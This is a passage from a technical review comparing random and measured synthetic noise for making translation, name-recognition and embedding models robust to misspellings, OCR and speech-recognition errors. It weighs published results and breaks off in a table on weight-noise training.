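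A later replication makes the explanation less convincing. In *Word Shape Matters*, Wang, Zhang and Xing (2020) proposed a way to encode the printed shape of letters. For comparison, they trained ordinary character-based transformers on the same four edits. On French text with human misspellings, the mixture raised the score from 28.86 to 48.72, a recovered share of 70 percent, and left the clean score unchanged. Random noise again prepared a model for human errors. But swaps alone did slightly better than the mixture, at 50.15. Deletion alone did worst, at 38.32, and lowered the clean score by almost 9 points. Wang and colleagues report that deletion interfered with training.

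If swaps at a rate of 10 percent are enough, the lack of deletions and insertions cannot explain why Belinkov and Bisk's models failed. In their French experiment, training on text with letters swapped in nearly every longer word slightly lowered the score on human errors, from 17.42 to 16.43. The replication's scores may not be comparable with those of the other two groups, even if the ranking within the experiment holds. Its clean-trained model scores 57.35 on clean French, while the other groups report 39.61 and 42.54 on the same benchmark.

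The share of changed words is a plausible alternative explanation. Belinkov and Bisk's scrambling and keyboard models were trained on hardly any correctly spelled words, whereas in the German test most words around a misspelling are correct. The lighter mixture is closer to the test, so the model can learn to use correct neighbours to identify a damaged word. Fresh noise may also help, because in a fixed noisy copy a rare word appears in only one or two damaged forms, which the model can memorise. Neither study varied the share or the freshness of the noise alone, so both explanations remain conjectures.

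Architecture can change the result too. Belinkov and Bisk's other model represents a word by the average of its character vectors. Training it on human errors raised its German score on such errors from 9.41 to 26.26 but lowered its Czech score from 3.25 to 1.58, while the convolutional model gained in both languages. Training the older recurrent model on the newer mixture, or the transformer on a fixed copy with every word scrambled, would settle the matter. Until someone does this, lighter and more varied noise looks like the best explanation, but it's a guess.

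### The lookup-table problem

Much of the 99 percent recovered share for German human errors may come from memorisation, which would make it weaker support for matching the real error distribution than it appears.

Belinkov and Bisk's German collection is a lookup table of 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 in total. They replaced 37 percent of the 4 million words in the training text, so each misspelling occurs about 440 times on average. Because the test errors come from the same table, a model can learn "Trozdem" as one more German word for "nevertheless" without learning anything about how Germans misspell words. The same calculation gives about 60 occurrences per misspelling in Czech and 12 in French. The recovered shares are lower in both languages than in German, but they don't follow the same order as the counts.

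Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge in a footnote that the training and test data share some of the replacements. They checked whether this reduced the proportion of test words the model had never seen, and found about the same proportion with human errors as with clean text. This result also implies that few of the misspellings in the test were new to the model, since new ones would have sharply raised the proportion of unseen words.

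As a control, Karpukhin and colleagues divided the human misspellings into two parts, trained a model on one and tested it on the other. The model behaved much like one trained without any noise, and they suggest this may be because the misspellings had too little variety for it to generalise. This is the most informative result in either paper because it reverses the apparent ranking: random edits helped with misspellings that were new to the model, while a list of real errors did not. They describe the result in two sentences and give no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown and readers can't check it against the rest of their results.

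The control is evidence against lookup tables, but much weaker evidence about measured noise in general. A table gives zero probability to every misspelling it doesn't contain, so it fails the coverage condition. A noising process fitted to the same list could do better, because it might learn that German writers drop the "t" from "tz" or the "h" after a vowel, and then produce misspellings that aren't on the list. Neither group built such a process, though Namysl and colleagues did for OCR errors in their work on name recognition.

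Memorisation did not inflate Karpukhin and colleagues' main result, because they kept the human misspellings out of training. But they still built their test with a lookup table, which they used to insert misspellings from Wikipedia and learners' essays into transcripts of talks. The misspellings are real, but a real transcript of a talk would not contain them in these places or at these rates.

### Errors in speech transcripts

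In *Toward Robust Neural Machine Translation for Noisy Input Sequences*, Sperber, Niehues and Waibel (2017) studied a similar question at the level of whole words instead of letters. They translated Spanish telephone conversations that a speech recogniser had transcribed with a word error rate of 41.3 percent, or about 41 word edits per 100 words spoken.

They added noise by making a random number of edits to each sentence, averaging about τ · n for a sentence of n words. At τ = 0.1, a ten-word sentence gets one edit on average. They split the edits at random into substitutions, insertions and deletions, and drew each new word uniformly from the vocabulary. They trained a model on clean transcripts and then trained it further on noisy ones.

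This gave moderate gains on the recogniser's output, but only when the noise was light. The results were poor at τ = 0.4, which is close to the recogniser's error rate. Sperber and colleagues suspect that heavy noise makes the training task too hard. If the input no longer contains the words needed to produce the reference translation, the model can learn to ignore the input and continue from the words it has already produced.

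They also tried to make the errors more realistic. Drawing new words by their frequency gave gains similar to those from drawing them uniformly. They also favoured substitutes with a similar spelling, as a stand-in for a similar sound, put more errors on short words, and raised the share of substitutions to match the recogniser. They report no noticeable improvement from any of these three changes, but give no figures. The refinements were rough approximations made by hand, so a noise model estimated from the recogniser's errors might still have helped.

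Training further on the recogniser's actual transcripts gave an even lower score, 32.55, which was below the clean-trained baseline. Sperber and colleagues attribute this to the high error rate and to the same errors recurring in every training pass. The result resembles the failed control with human misspellings, where the training errors were also real and limited in variety.

Di Gangi, Enyedi and colleagues (2019), however, found in *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Clean and Noisy Speech Transcripts* that real transcripts can help. They adapted a strong translation model on a large amount of data that included recogniser output. The model then translated similar input better, but clean text slightly worse. Adapting on clean and noisy versions of the same sentences gave the best results on both types of input. The outcomes of the two studies may differ because of the amount of data,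 the quality of the recogniser or the clean copies.

BLEU can also make one kind of training noise look better than it is. Noisy input tends to make translations shorter, and BLEU penalises short output. In Sperber and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with only deletions scored well because it learned to write more words than it read. Without the length penalty, it did substantially worse than the model trained with the full recipe. Karpukhin and colleagues deleted letters rather than words, so this effect may not explain their results, but they report only BLEU.

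### Ordinary error rates and Reddit posts

The German gain of 10.85 points is for text with 39 percent of its words misspelled, far more than in most writing. The gain falls to 3.39 points when 9.72 percent are misspelled. The preprint by Karpukhin and colleagues also includes a lower noise setting, with 2.44 percent of words misspelled in German, 3.32 percent in French and 1.56 percent in Czech. At that setting, German gains 0.22 points, French gains 1.15 and Czech loses 0.12.

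At this level, errors lower the noise-trained German model's score by 0.58 points, compared with 1.47 for the clean-trained model, but the noise-trained model starts 0.67 points lower on clean text. By linear interpolation, the two models would score equally when errors affect about 1.8 percent of words for German and 2.3 percent for Czech. French has no such threshold, because noise training slightly improved its clean score. These thresholds are rough, partly because differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

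Reddit posts lie close to this range. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that 2.18 percent of the English words in MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations, are misspelled. When Karpukhin and colleagues applied their mixture to this collection, the score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English into French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. The break-even rates would suggest an effect near zero even if random noise prepares a model perfectly well for the misspellings in these posts.

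Another reason they offer for the result is that Reddit posts differ from edited text mainly in slang, new names, foreign words, grammar and emoticons. Spelling differences often involve much more than one edit, such as when French writers shorten "catholique" to "catho". Noise designed for this kind of text has worked better. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports higher accuracy after further training on noise that imitates social media. Karpukhin and colleagues note that this noise included random emoticons, stopwords and profanity as well as character edits, and that the study did not measure the effect of the spelling errors separately. The study therefore supports matching the kinds of difference found in real input, but provides little evidence about matching the frequencies of misspellings.

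Training on real Reddit posts and their translations helped in Peters and Martins's experiments too. From English into French, it raised a small translation model's score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, from 77.51 to 79.37. This training also teaches the model Reddit's vocabulary and style, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of spelling errors.

They call it an open question whether synthetic noise helps with natural errors. They did not test noise training on large models, but they found that several of these withstand character errors far better than a small conventional translator, so noise training may help them less. They estimated how many COMET points a model would lose if every word of a German text had two neighbouring letters swapped. The small translator would lose 66 points and GPT-3.5 would lose 4, although their scores on clean text were only 1.4 points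 apart. NLLB, an open translation model for 202 languages that was not trained specifically for robustness, would lose 18. Size alone does not explain these differences, since a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB handled swaps far better than M2M, another multilingual translator of about the same size.

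## What does a measured error distribution add to random noise?

Neither translation study estimated a noising process from real errors. Namysl and colleagues did this for scanned text in 2020, and again with a more elaborate process in 2021. Both times, they compared the measured noise with random noise in otherwise identical models. In the 2021 experiment, training with random noise raised the score by 3.3 points on output from the engine whose errors they had measured, and the best measured noise raised it by another 1.4. On output from an older version of that engine, measured noise gave no further gain over random noise.

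### Training on exactly the test noise

The 2020 experiment used CoNLL 2003, a collection of English news with annotated names of persons, locations, organisations and a fourth, miscellaneous class. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a text contains 90 names and a model marks 80, of which 72 are correct. Its precision is 72/80, or 90 percent, its recall is 72/90, or 80 percent, and its F1 is 2 · 0.9 · 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 84.7 out of 100. A name counts as correct only if the model finds all of its words and picks the right class, so one misread word can make the whole name count as wrong.

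The main model scored 92.05 on clean text and 76.44 on text with OCR errors. Training with random noise raised the score on text with OCR errors to 84.79, recovering 53 percent of the loss, and slightly improved the score on clean text. Namysl and colleagues repeated this with other ways of turning words into vectors and with two German collections. Across all eight combinations, random noise recovered between 37 and 58 percent of the loss.

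They then trained models using the confusion matrix measured from Tesseract's output, which were "at most slightly better". They show this comparison only in a bar chart, alongside results for random noise at several levels. They concluded that a developer doesn't necessarily need to know the exact noise distribution, but added in a footnote that this needed more thorough analysis.

The caution in the footnote was justified, because Namysl and colleagues drew the test errors from the same confusion matrix, one character at a time, rather than directly from an OCR engine. The test therefore contained no merged letters or badly printed passages, so a noise model that reproduced them could not have scored any better for doing so.

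However, on the narrower question of which characters replace which, the test favoured measured noise as much as a test can, because the training and test noise had exactly the same distribution, with no estimation error. If knowing the exact character confusions brings only a slight gain under those conditions, a confusion matrix estimated from a finite sample of pages from another source is unlikely to bring a large one.

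An analysis of the remaining mistakes suggests why the replacements matter so little. Random noise reduced mistakes on words with one or several wrong characters, and in every class of name. It even helped on words without errors, which Namysl and colleagues attribute to the damage to neighbouring words. A model that had learned only particular confusions, such as "l" for "I", would be unlikely to improve on intact words. The training more likely taught the model to rely less on any single spelling, which would also explain why the same random noise recovered 50 and 65 percent of the loss on two collections of human misspellings.

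### A noise model learned from an OCR engine

In 2021, Namysl and colleagues asked whether a more realistic noise model would change the result. They suggested that measuring the confusion matrix might have helped so little because both matrices spread errors too evenly across sentences, whereas real OCR errors cluster.

To get enough examples of real OCR errors, they rendered 10 million English sentences as images, each in one of 90 fonts, distorted the images at random and ran Tesseract 4 on them. This gave them 10 million pairs of clean and misread sentences without any manual transcription. They then trained a character-level translation model on these pairs to turn the clean text into the misread text, which is the reverse of what an OCR corrector learns.

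This generator adds noise to a training sentence by sampling each output character from its predicted probabilities. Looking for the most probable output, as an ordinary translation system would, would add hardly any noise, because Tesseract reads most words correctly and that output is usually the clean word.

One version handled each word separately, which made it easy to carry the labels over. The other handled the whole sentence and could take the surrounding words into account, but its labels had to be carried over by aligning the clean and noisy sentences, and it often did poorly on long sentences.

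For the tests, they ran OCR on rendered sentences from CoNLL 2003, with different distortions and backgrounds from those used in training. The errors therefore come directly from the OCR engine, which removes the main weakness of the 2020 test, although the pages are still artificial. They estimated a new confusion matrix from the same parallel text, so the matrix and the generator learned from the same data. These are the F1 scores with data augmentation. The Tesseract 4 column is for the hardest of three test sets, which has both warped images and pixel noise.

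| Training noise | Clean text | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.54 | 84.71 | 80.48 | 88.79 |
| Random | 92.39 | 88.01 | 85.59 | 90.77 |
| Measured confusion matrix | 92.56 | 88.62 | 85.29 | 90.82 |
| Learned generator, by word | 92.76 | 89.39 | 85.38 | 90.92 |
| Learned generator, by sentence | 92.81 | 88.96 | 84.38 | 90.77 |

On Tesseract 4, the best noise model gains 4.68 points over training without noise. Random noise accounts for 3.30 of those points, or about 70 percent. Measuring the confusion matrix adds 0.61 points (13 percent), and replacing the matrix with the word-level generator adds another 0.77 (16 percent). Random noise recovers 42 percent of the loss, the matrix 50 percent and the generator 60 percent.

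The generator's lead over the matrix is statistically significant. Each score is a mean over five runs, with standard deviations below 0.2 points for all the noise models on this set. Random noise accounts for a similar share of the best gain, 69 percent, on the set with warped images but no pixel noise. When stability training replaces augmentation, all the gains are smaller, but random noise still accounts for about 70 percent of the best one.

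On the easiest set, which has only pixel noise, the sentence-level generator gives the best gain, 0.94 points, and random noise gives a little under half of that. The clean-trained model loses only one point to errors there, so the measured noise recovers a larger share of a very small loss.

The generator has a larger advantage in part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels every word as a noun, verb and so on. On the hardest Tesseract 4 set, accuracy was 86.97 percent without noise training, 92.12 percent with the matrix and 93.65 percent with the word-level generator. Namysl and colleagues give no score for random noise on this task, so we can't divide up the gain in the same way.

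### What did the generator get right?

Namysl and colleagues offer the clustering of errors across sentences as the explanation, but their own results fit it poorly. The word-level generator corrupts each word independently, so it can't garble a whole passage the way bad printing would. The sentence-level version could in principle do this, but it scored lower on the sets with warped images.

A likelier explanation is that the generator reproduces how errors combine within a word. In the test data, for example, "fixtures" was misread as "fixtuvzs", with two wrong letters side by side. A confusion matrix treats the two errors as independent, so it spreads the same number of wrong characters over more words. The generator can put several errors in one word and none in the next few.

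But this also changes how many words the noise damages, which may by itself explain part of the gain. Namysl and colleagues found that the word-level generator damaged 18 percent of the words in the name recognition data and 19.5 percent in the tagging data. Accuracy on clean tagging data fell slightly, and they think this is because the generator damaged enough words to shift the balance towards noisy text. They do not give the same figures for the confusion matrix or for random noise.

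By a rough calculation, the random table from the first section damages 36 percent of four-letter words and 58 percent of eight-letter words at a noise level of 10 percent. If the 2021 experiment kept that level, which was the main setting in 2020, random noise damaged at least twice as many words as the generator did. The engine had damaged 16 percent of the words in the test set. The generator would then have been better than random noise in both the pattern and the amount of errors.

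An experiment that lowered the random noise until it damaged 18 percent of words would separate the effect of the error pattern from the effect of the number of errors. Without that experiment, the 1.38-point difference between random noise and the generator combines both effects, and the effect of the pattern alone may be smaller.

### An older engine and human misspellings

Tesseract 3 is an earlier version of the engine that the generator learned from, and its output had more errors, with 23 percent of words damaged. Random noise raised the score from 80.48 to 85.59, while the matrix reached 85.29 and the word-level generator 85.38. These scores are too close to rank, and the recovered shares are all between 40 and 42 percent. Only the sentence-level generator was clearly worse, at 84.38. The advantage of measured noise over random noise on Tesseract 4 apparently came from matching that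 version's particular errors.

This makes measuring the error distribution less useful in practice. An archive often holds text that several engines produced over the years, and there may be no record of which engine processed which page. Namysl and colleagues argue that a developer can often identify the engine even when the exact error distribution is unknown, and their result on Tesseract 4 supports measuring the distribution when the engine is known. Only 1,000 sentence pairs were enough for the generator to beat random noise on all three Tesseract 4 sets. A wrong guess about the engine also does little harm, at least with the word-level generator, which fell only 0.2 points behind random noise on Tesseract 3.

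On human misspellings, training with random noise scored 90.77, with the matrix 90.82, and with the word-level generator 90.92. The last two had learned from OCR errors, so this tests how well they transfer to a different kind of error. The differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Namysl and colleagues suggest that human and OCR errors share features that training can exploit. Since random noise does practically as well, these features may be only wrong, missing and extra letters. Like the translation studies, the test is weakened by taking its misspellings from lookup tables.

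### Putting real errors into the word vectors

The models in these experiments are trained on labelled sentences, but their word vectors (embeddings) come partly from FLAIR, a language model that processes text character by character and was trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. That text contains almost no OCR errors, so FLAIR could not properly learn vectors for misread words. Namysl and colleagues therefore trained FLAIR again on the misread half of their parallel text.

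| Word vectors and training noise | Clean text | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vectors, no noise | 92.54 | 84.71 | 80.48 | 88.79 |
| Standard vectors, random noise | 92.39 | 88.01 | 85.59 | 90.77 |
| Retrained vectors, no noise | 92.09 | 88.17 | 83.83 | 89.60 |
| Retrained vectors, random noise | 92.45 | 90.12 | 87.28 | 91.10 |

On Tesseract 4, the new vectors alone helped as much as random noise alone. Together they reached 90.12, which is a recovered share of 69 percent and is 0.73 points above the learned generator with standard vectors. So the best result on this set came from random training noise combined with vectors that reflect the real errors.

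The new vectors also helped on Tesseract 3, where they added 1.69 points to the result from random noise alone and the learned generator had added nothing. Both were trained on the same Tesseract 4 output. The vectors may have helped more because the language model is trained on misread words in millions of contexts, so it can learn which intact words appear in similar contexts, however the misread words are spelled. This is a guess, since the experiment does not show what the vectors encode.

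The comparison also lacks a control. The standard vectors came from different training text and perhaps slightly different settings, and Namysl and colleagues plan to compare against a language model trained on the clean half of their own corpus. The change of corpus alone is unlikely to explain most of the gain, though, because the new vectors were worse on clean text and 3.5 points better on Tesseract 4. Namysl and colleagues also did not combine the new vectors with the learned generator, so it is unknown whether measured training noise would still help once the vectors reflect real errors.

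### Noise measured from people's writing

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) estimated the probabilities of human errors from essays and web discussions in Czech, English, German and Russian that annotators had corrected. Their noise model covers eight kinds of error: accents, capitals, spelling, word endings and beginnings, punctuation, spaces, word order, and common phrases that writers confuse. For each sentence, the model draws an error rate from a distribution with the spread found in the corpus, then draws the errors. It therefore reproduces the difference between careful and careless sentences, which a confusion matrix can't.

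They also tested on real errors where users had made them, which the studies with lookup tables did not do. The test set contains 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into a translation website, with corrected versions and English translations. A translation model trained on clean text scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals. Training on a mixture of clean and artificially noisy text raised the score on the originals to 47.0, recovering 49 percent of the difference, and lowered the score on the corrected sentences by 0.4 points.

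This is good evidence that noise training carries over to real users, but it doesn't show that measuring the error distribution mattered, because Náplava and colleagues did not train a model on random noise for comparison. The recovered share is close to the 50 percent that Karpukhin and colleagues got from random edits in German, but the languages, translators and test texts all differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

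They conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the distribution of error types. They tested this by adding more and more errors to the test text of models trained on clean text, and accuracy fell about equally fast with the errors of native speakers and those of language learners. Because none of these models had been trained on errors, the result doesn't show which errors to train on and isn't evidence in favor of random noise.

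Some of their other results suggest that the kinds of error do matter. Lower-casing an entire English text cut the F1 of their name recogniser from 91.68 to 49.01, and removing all accents from informal Czech, as many people do when typing online, lowered the translator's score by about 10 BLEU points. Random character edits will almost never lower-case a sentence or strip all its accents. A developer who expects such input needs to add these changes to the training noise, but can do so with a hand-written rule, without measuring any frequencies.

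Uzbek documents are an extreme case of random noise missing a kind of error, because they mix Cyrillic and Latin letters that look identical but have different character codes. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) reports that a corrector trained on random visual noise raised the character error rate of real scans from 5.78 to 6.19 percent, while the same corrector trained on swaps between such letters lowered it to 4.91 percent.

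### Correcting the text first

One can also correct the input before it reaches the model and leave the model unchanged. A corpus that pairs clean text with noisy text can train either an error generator or a corrector, depending on which side is the input. Namysl and colleagues tried two correctors on the input to their name recogniser, which was trained on clean text. Hunspell is a common spell checker, and Natas is a character-level translation model for OCR errors, which they trained on their own parallel text.

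Hunspell and Natas at first changed too many correct words, so Namysl and colleagues added every word of the test sets to the correctors' dictionaries, an advantage no real user would have. On the hardest Tesseract 4 set, Hunspell then raised the score from 84.71 to 85.80, while Natas lowered it to 84.50. Training on random noise reached 88.01 without using the test vocabulary. On part-of-speech tagging, Natas was the better corrector at 88.94 percent, but training on the measured matrix beat it by 3 points.

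Natas repaired more words overall but few of those in names, which are rare in ordinary text. Hunspell had all the names in its dictionary and cut the share of damaged words within names from 16.7 to 10.0 percent, but this raised F1 by only 1.1 points. One reason may be that a corrector must output a single guess for each word. If it turns a misread surname into a common noun, the recogniser gets no indication that the word was doubtful. The comparison is a little unfair to correction, because the recogniser was trained only on clean text and could not adapt to the corrector's mistakes.

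Náplava and colleagues found that noise training worked better than correcting the input first for translation, but worse for name recognition and grammatical analysis. On the genuine Czech sentences, translation after correction scored 44.1 BLEU, a recovered share of 11 percent, compared with 49 percent for noise training. They attribute the difference between tasks to the amount of training data. A translation model learns from a huge corpus, so it can learn to handle errors while learning to translate, but a few thousand labelled sentences may not be enough for a tagger to learn both its task and how to handle errors.

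The quality of the correctors is a more plausible reason for the disagreement than the amount of data, which can't be the whole explanation because both groups used the same English news collection for name recognition. Náplava and colleagues used a neural corrector that processes the whole sentence and was the best available for Czech, German and Russian, while Hunspell and this version of Natas process one word at a time. The errors also differ, since a learner's mistake usually leaves more of the word intact than a bad scan does. For these two tasks, Náplava's group generated the test errors with its own noise model, whose probabilities it had estimated from the same kind of corrected essays that corrector developers train on. These errors may therefore have been easier to correct than those of other writers.

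### Genuine newspaper scans

None of the name recognition tests used text from real scans. *Cheap Character Noise for OCR-Robust Multilingual Embeddings* (Michail, Opitz and colleagues, 2025) also tested random and realistic training noise on real historical newspapers, where realistic noise did much worse than random noise.

Michail and colleagues worked on semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, across languages if necessary. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors, but OCR errors disrupt this. They took the multilingual model M-GTE and trained it a little further on 20,000 pairs of a clean sentence from a TED talk and a noisy copy. The training pulls the vectors of each pair together and pushes those of different sentences apart. The method is related to stability training and needs no labels.

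Their random noise changed 5 percent of the characters through substitutions, insertions and deletions. For the realistic noise, they rendered the sentences as images and ran Tesseract on them. One version imitated old print, with German text in a blackletter font and French text with scanning distortions. The other had black and white specks scattered over the page. They made two of the test sets in the same two ways, and in these the model must pick the correct translation of a sentence from five candidates. The third test set contains sentences from Luxembourgish newspapers printed between 1840 and 1950, with real digitisation errors. Here the model must match each sentence to its modern translation. The scores are percentages of correct choices.

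| Training noise | Simulated old print | Simulated specks | Genuine newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Random | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| Simulated old print | 83.2 | 86.0 | 84.3 |
| Simulated specks | 82.8 | 86.1 | 82.8 |

On the simulated pages, the result resembles that of Namysl and colleagues. Realistic noise is better, by 1.0 point on old print and 2.1 on specks, and random noise achieves 80 and 53 percent of the gain from matched noise. On the genuine newspapers, random noise gains 4.1 points while the old-print noise gains 0.5 and the speck noise loses 1.0. (The discussion in the paper puts both realistic models below the untrained one, which does not agree with its table.)

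Narrowness may explain the failure better than the amount of noise does. The speck noise did worst even though its character error rates, 5.1 to 5.4 percent, were almost the same as those of the random noise. Each of the realistic versions came from one engine and very few fonts and defects. Specks mostly make Tesseract insert stray marks, and the blackletter font leads to a few systematic confusions, such as "Curopa" for "Europa". A model can learn to ignore exactly these errors without becoming robust to others. Namysl and colleagues trained their generator on 90 fonts with varied distortions, and it lost almost nothing on an unfamiliar engine. If this explanation is right, realistic noise is risky when it comes from a single narrow source, much like the lists of misspellings in machine translation.

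The newspapers differ from the training text in language and spelling as well as in OCR errors. The further training did not include Luxembourgish, whose spelling changed over the period. Michail and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also help with spelling variants and that their study can't separate these from recognition errors. Random letter changes resemble old spellings at least as much as errors from specks do, so part of random noise's lead may come from the language rather than the scans. The comparison also covers only one embedding model, because the second one they used elsewhere does not support Luxembourgish.

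In their later paper, *A Recipe for Adapting Multilingual Embedders to OCR-Error Robustness and Historical Texts* (2026), Michail, Psychias and colleagues treat old spelling as a separate problem from OCR noise. They adapt the same kind of model to both in several steps and report consistent improvements on simulated errors and on genuine historical collections.

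## How closely must the amount of noise match?

On scanned text, the learned generator may have beaten random noise partly because it damaged fewer words. Other comparisons of realistic and random noise also often change the level of noise along with the kind. Experiments that vary only the level suggest that models tolerate a fairly wide range of training levels. Training with more noise than the test data contains sometimes helps a little, but not reliably enough to make it a rule.

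Researchers also measure the amount of noise in different ways. Some count the characters or words that the noise changes, some count the sentences that contain any noise, and those who work with sensors use the variance of the added noise.

### A wide range of good levels for name recognition

Namysl and colleagues (2020) trained an English name recogniser on several levels of random noise and tested it on text with errors drawn from Tesseract's confusion matrix, with five repetitions. On the noisy text, every level above zero beat training on clean text, and levels from 10 to 30 percent gave the best results.

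The test text had a character error rate of 8.9 percent. For five-letter words, a setting of 10 percent in the random table produces nearly 11 edits per 100 characters, and 30 percent produces about 32. The best range therefore starts close to the test level and extends to more than three times it. At 30 percent, random noise damages about 83 percent of five-letter words, while the test errors damaged 36 percent of all words.

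The clean copy in the training loss may explain this tolerance, because the model still learns from the intact sentence however badly the noise damages the other copy. The weight of the noisy copy, α, worked best between 0.5 and 2, and accuracy on clean text was lower at 5.

### Coptic manuscripts with more and less damage

Chaoui and Khoury (2025), in *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French*, trained two translation models on Bible verses and tested them on 1,460 verses from four other books of the Bible. They tested every combination of five noise levels in training and five in testing. The noise level was the share of verses that were corrupted. In a corrupted verse, each character had a 2 percent chance of disappearing, a 2 percent chance of changing places with a neighbour and a 10 percent chance of turning into a similar-looking letter. These chances were the same at every noise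 level.

The table gives the COMET scores, multiplied by 100, for the stronger of the two models, which already knew some Coptic and French.

| Test verses corrupted | Trained on 0% | Trained on 10% | Trained on 30% | Trained on 50% | Trained on 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 10% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| 30% | 67.9 | 70.8 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
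| 50% | 65.0 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| 100% | 57.9 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.8 |

More training noise helps on damaged verses much more than it hurts on clean ones. Training with full noise scores 10.9 points higher than clean training when every test verse is corrupted, and 1.2 points lower when the test verses are clean. Corrupting only 10 percent of the training verses is enough to gain 8.6 of those 10.9 points.

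Beyond that dose, the exact level hardly matters. For both models, the best training level in each row beats the matched level by at most 0.4 points. Chaoui and Khoury recommend 50 percent as a general compromise, but if all five test levels are equally likely, training at 30, 50 or 100 percent gives the first model almost the same average score, about 70.7. They report no repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. The test noise also follows the same rules as the training noise, so the grid shows how much the level matters when the kind of noise is exactly right, not how the models would handle real damaged manuscripts.

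### What noise training costs on clean input

The harm was greater in a study of telescope alignment. Arteaga-Marrero, Iborra-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Coarse Alignment and Cophasing of a Distributed-Aperture Telescope*, trained a network to estimate from a simulated telescope image how far each of four mirrors had shifted or tilted. They added noisy copies of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The signal-to-noise ratio of these copies ranged from 20 decibels (signal power 100 times noise power) to 40 decibels (10,000 times).

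On clean images, the error in the mirrors' positions rose with every increase in the share of noisy copies. Averaged over the four mirrors, it went from 13.1 micrometres to 13.7, 14.4, 15.0 and 15.3. Each figure comes from ten training runs on different splits of the data. The error in tilt rose by 23 percent in one direction and 30 percent in the other.

On noisy images, the best share of training images to copy depended on the noise level. Below 20 decibels, copying every image was best. At 20 decibels, copying every image gave the lowest tilt errors, while copying half gave the lowest position errors. At 40 decibels, copying a quarter was best, and above 40 decibels, training without any noise was best. These comparisons use only the best of the ten models at each setting, so they don't show how much the best share varies from run to run.

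A linear model with a single feature shows why such a trade-off arises. Let the feature have variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and let the noise, when there is any, also have variance 1. The formula from the theory section then gives these average squared errors:

| Training input | Learned weight | Error on clean input | Error on noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half clean, half noisy | 0.667 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
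| Noisy only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The model has only one weight, and the best weight for clean input is not the best for noisy input. But the half-and-half mixture achieves 89 percent of the possible improvement on noisy input with 44 percent of the harm on clean input, so a mixture is a good hedge for a developer who doesn't know how noisy the input will be. A deep network can do better if it can estimate the amount of noise from the input, which may be why the Coptic models lost so little on clean verses. The harm on clean input still matters when real errors are rare, as in the translation study, where random noise barely helped or even made results slightly worse at ordinary rates of misspelling.

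The coverage bound also supports training on a mixture of noise levels, because its factor C is at most 5 when training draws equally from five levels and one of them is the real level.

A model trained on a mixture of noise levels can still perform poorly at some of them. *One Size Fits All* (2020) examines this problem in image denoisers. A denoiser trained on levels drawn uniformly from a range can perform much worse than a specialised one, usually at the low end of the range. One likely reason is that the noisiest images produce the largest errors and dominate the average loss. The paper therefore considers training on more images with little noise and fewer with a lot.

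### Training above the measured level

One experiment found that slightly more noise than the measured amount worked best. Osvaldová, Gajdošech and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models*, measured the noise of depth cameras by scanning a flat white card at various distances and angles. They then trained networks to pick out a figurine in 180 synthetic scans and 10 real ones, adding noise to the synthetic scans at multiples of the measured level from 0 to 4, in steps of 0.25. They tested the networks on 25 other real scans.

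Training with noise at 1.25 times the measured standard deviation gave the best result. Osvaldová and colleagues suggest that the extra noise stands in for other kinds of noise that their model leaves out. If the missing noise is independent of the measured noise, their variances add. Training at 1.25 times the measured level would then match the total noise exactly if the missing noise had a standard deviation three quarters as large as the measured noise, because 1² + 0.75² = 1.25².

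Another study of real measurements supports this idea. *Neural network analysis of neutron and X-ray reflectivity data* (2022) trained eleven networks with different amounts of noise to analyse thin films from how they reflect X-rays or neutrons. On 242 real measurements, the best noise level for training was about 0.3, and it hardly depended on how noisy the measurements were. The paper's explanation is that the added noise makes up for systematic differences between the simulated and real data, so it doesn't need to imitate the random noise.

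The camera result is weak evidence, though. The second-best peak was at a multiple of 2, but the worst result was at 1.75. A real effect of the noise level would be unlikely to vary so sharply between such close multiples, and Osvaldová and colleagues report no repeated runs. If the level made no difference, the best of the 17 results would still be at a multiple above 1 about 71 percent of the time, because 12 of the 17 multiples are above 1.

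The average also hides a difference between near and distant objects. Scans of distant objects contain more noise, and the network trained at a multiple of 2 did well on them. On scans of near objects, networks trained at 1.5 or more missed fine details.

### Is slightly too much noise a good general rule?

The most thoroughly repeated experiment in favour of extra noise adds the noise to a network's weights instead of its input. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* trained image classifiers at seven noise levels and tested them at several, averaging over three trained models and ten samples of test noise. The scores are percentages of images classified correctly on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images.

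| Test noise | Accuracy with matched training noise | Best accuracy | Training noise for best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.64 | 77.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 75.82 | 76.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 70.43 | 71.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.07 | 59.39 | 61.36 | 0.08 |

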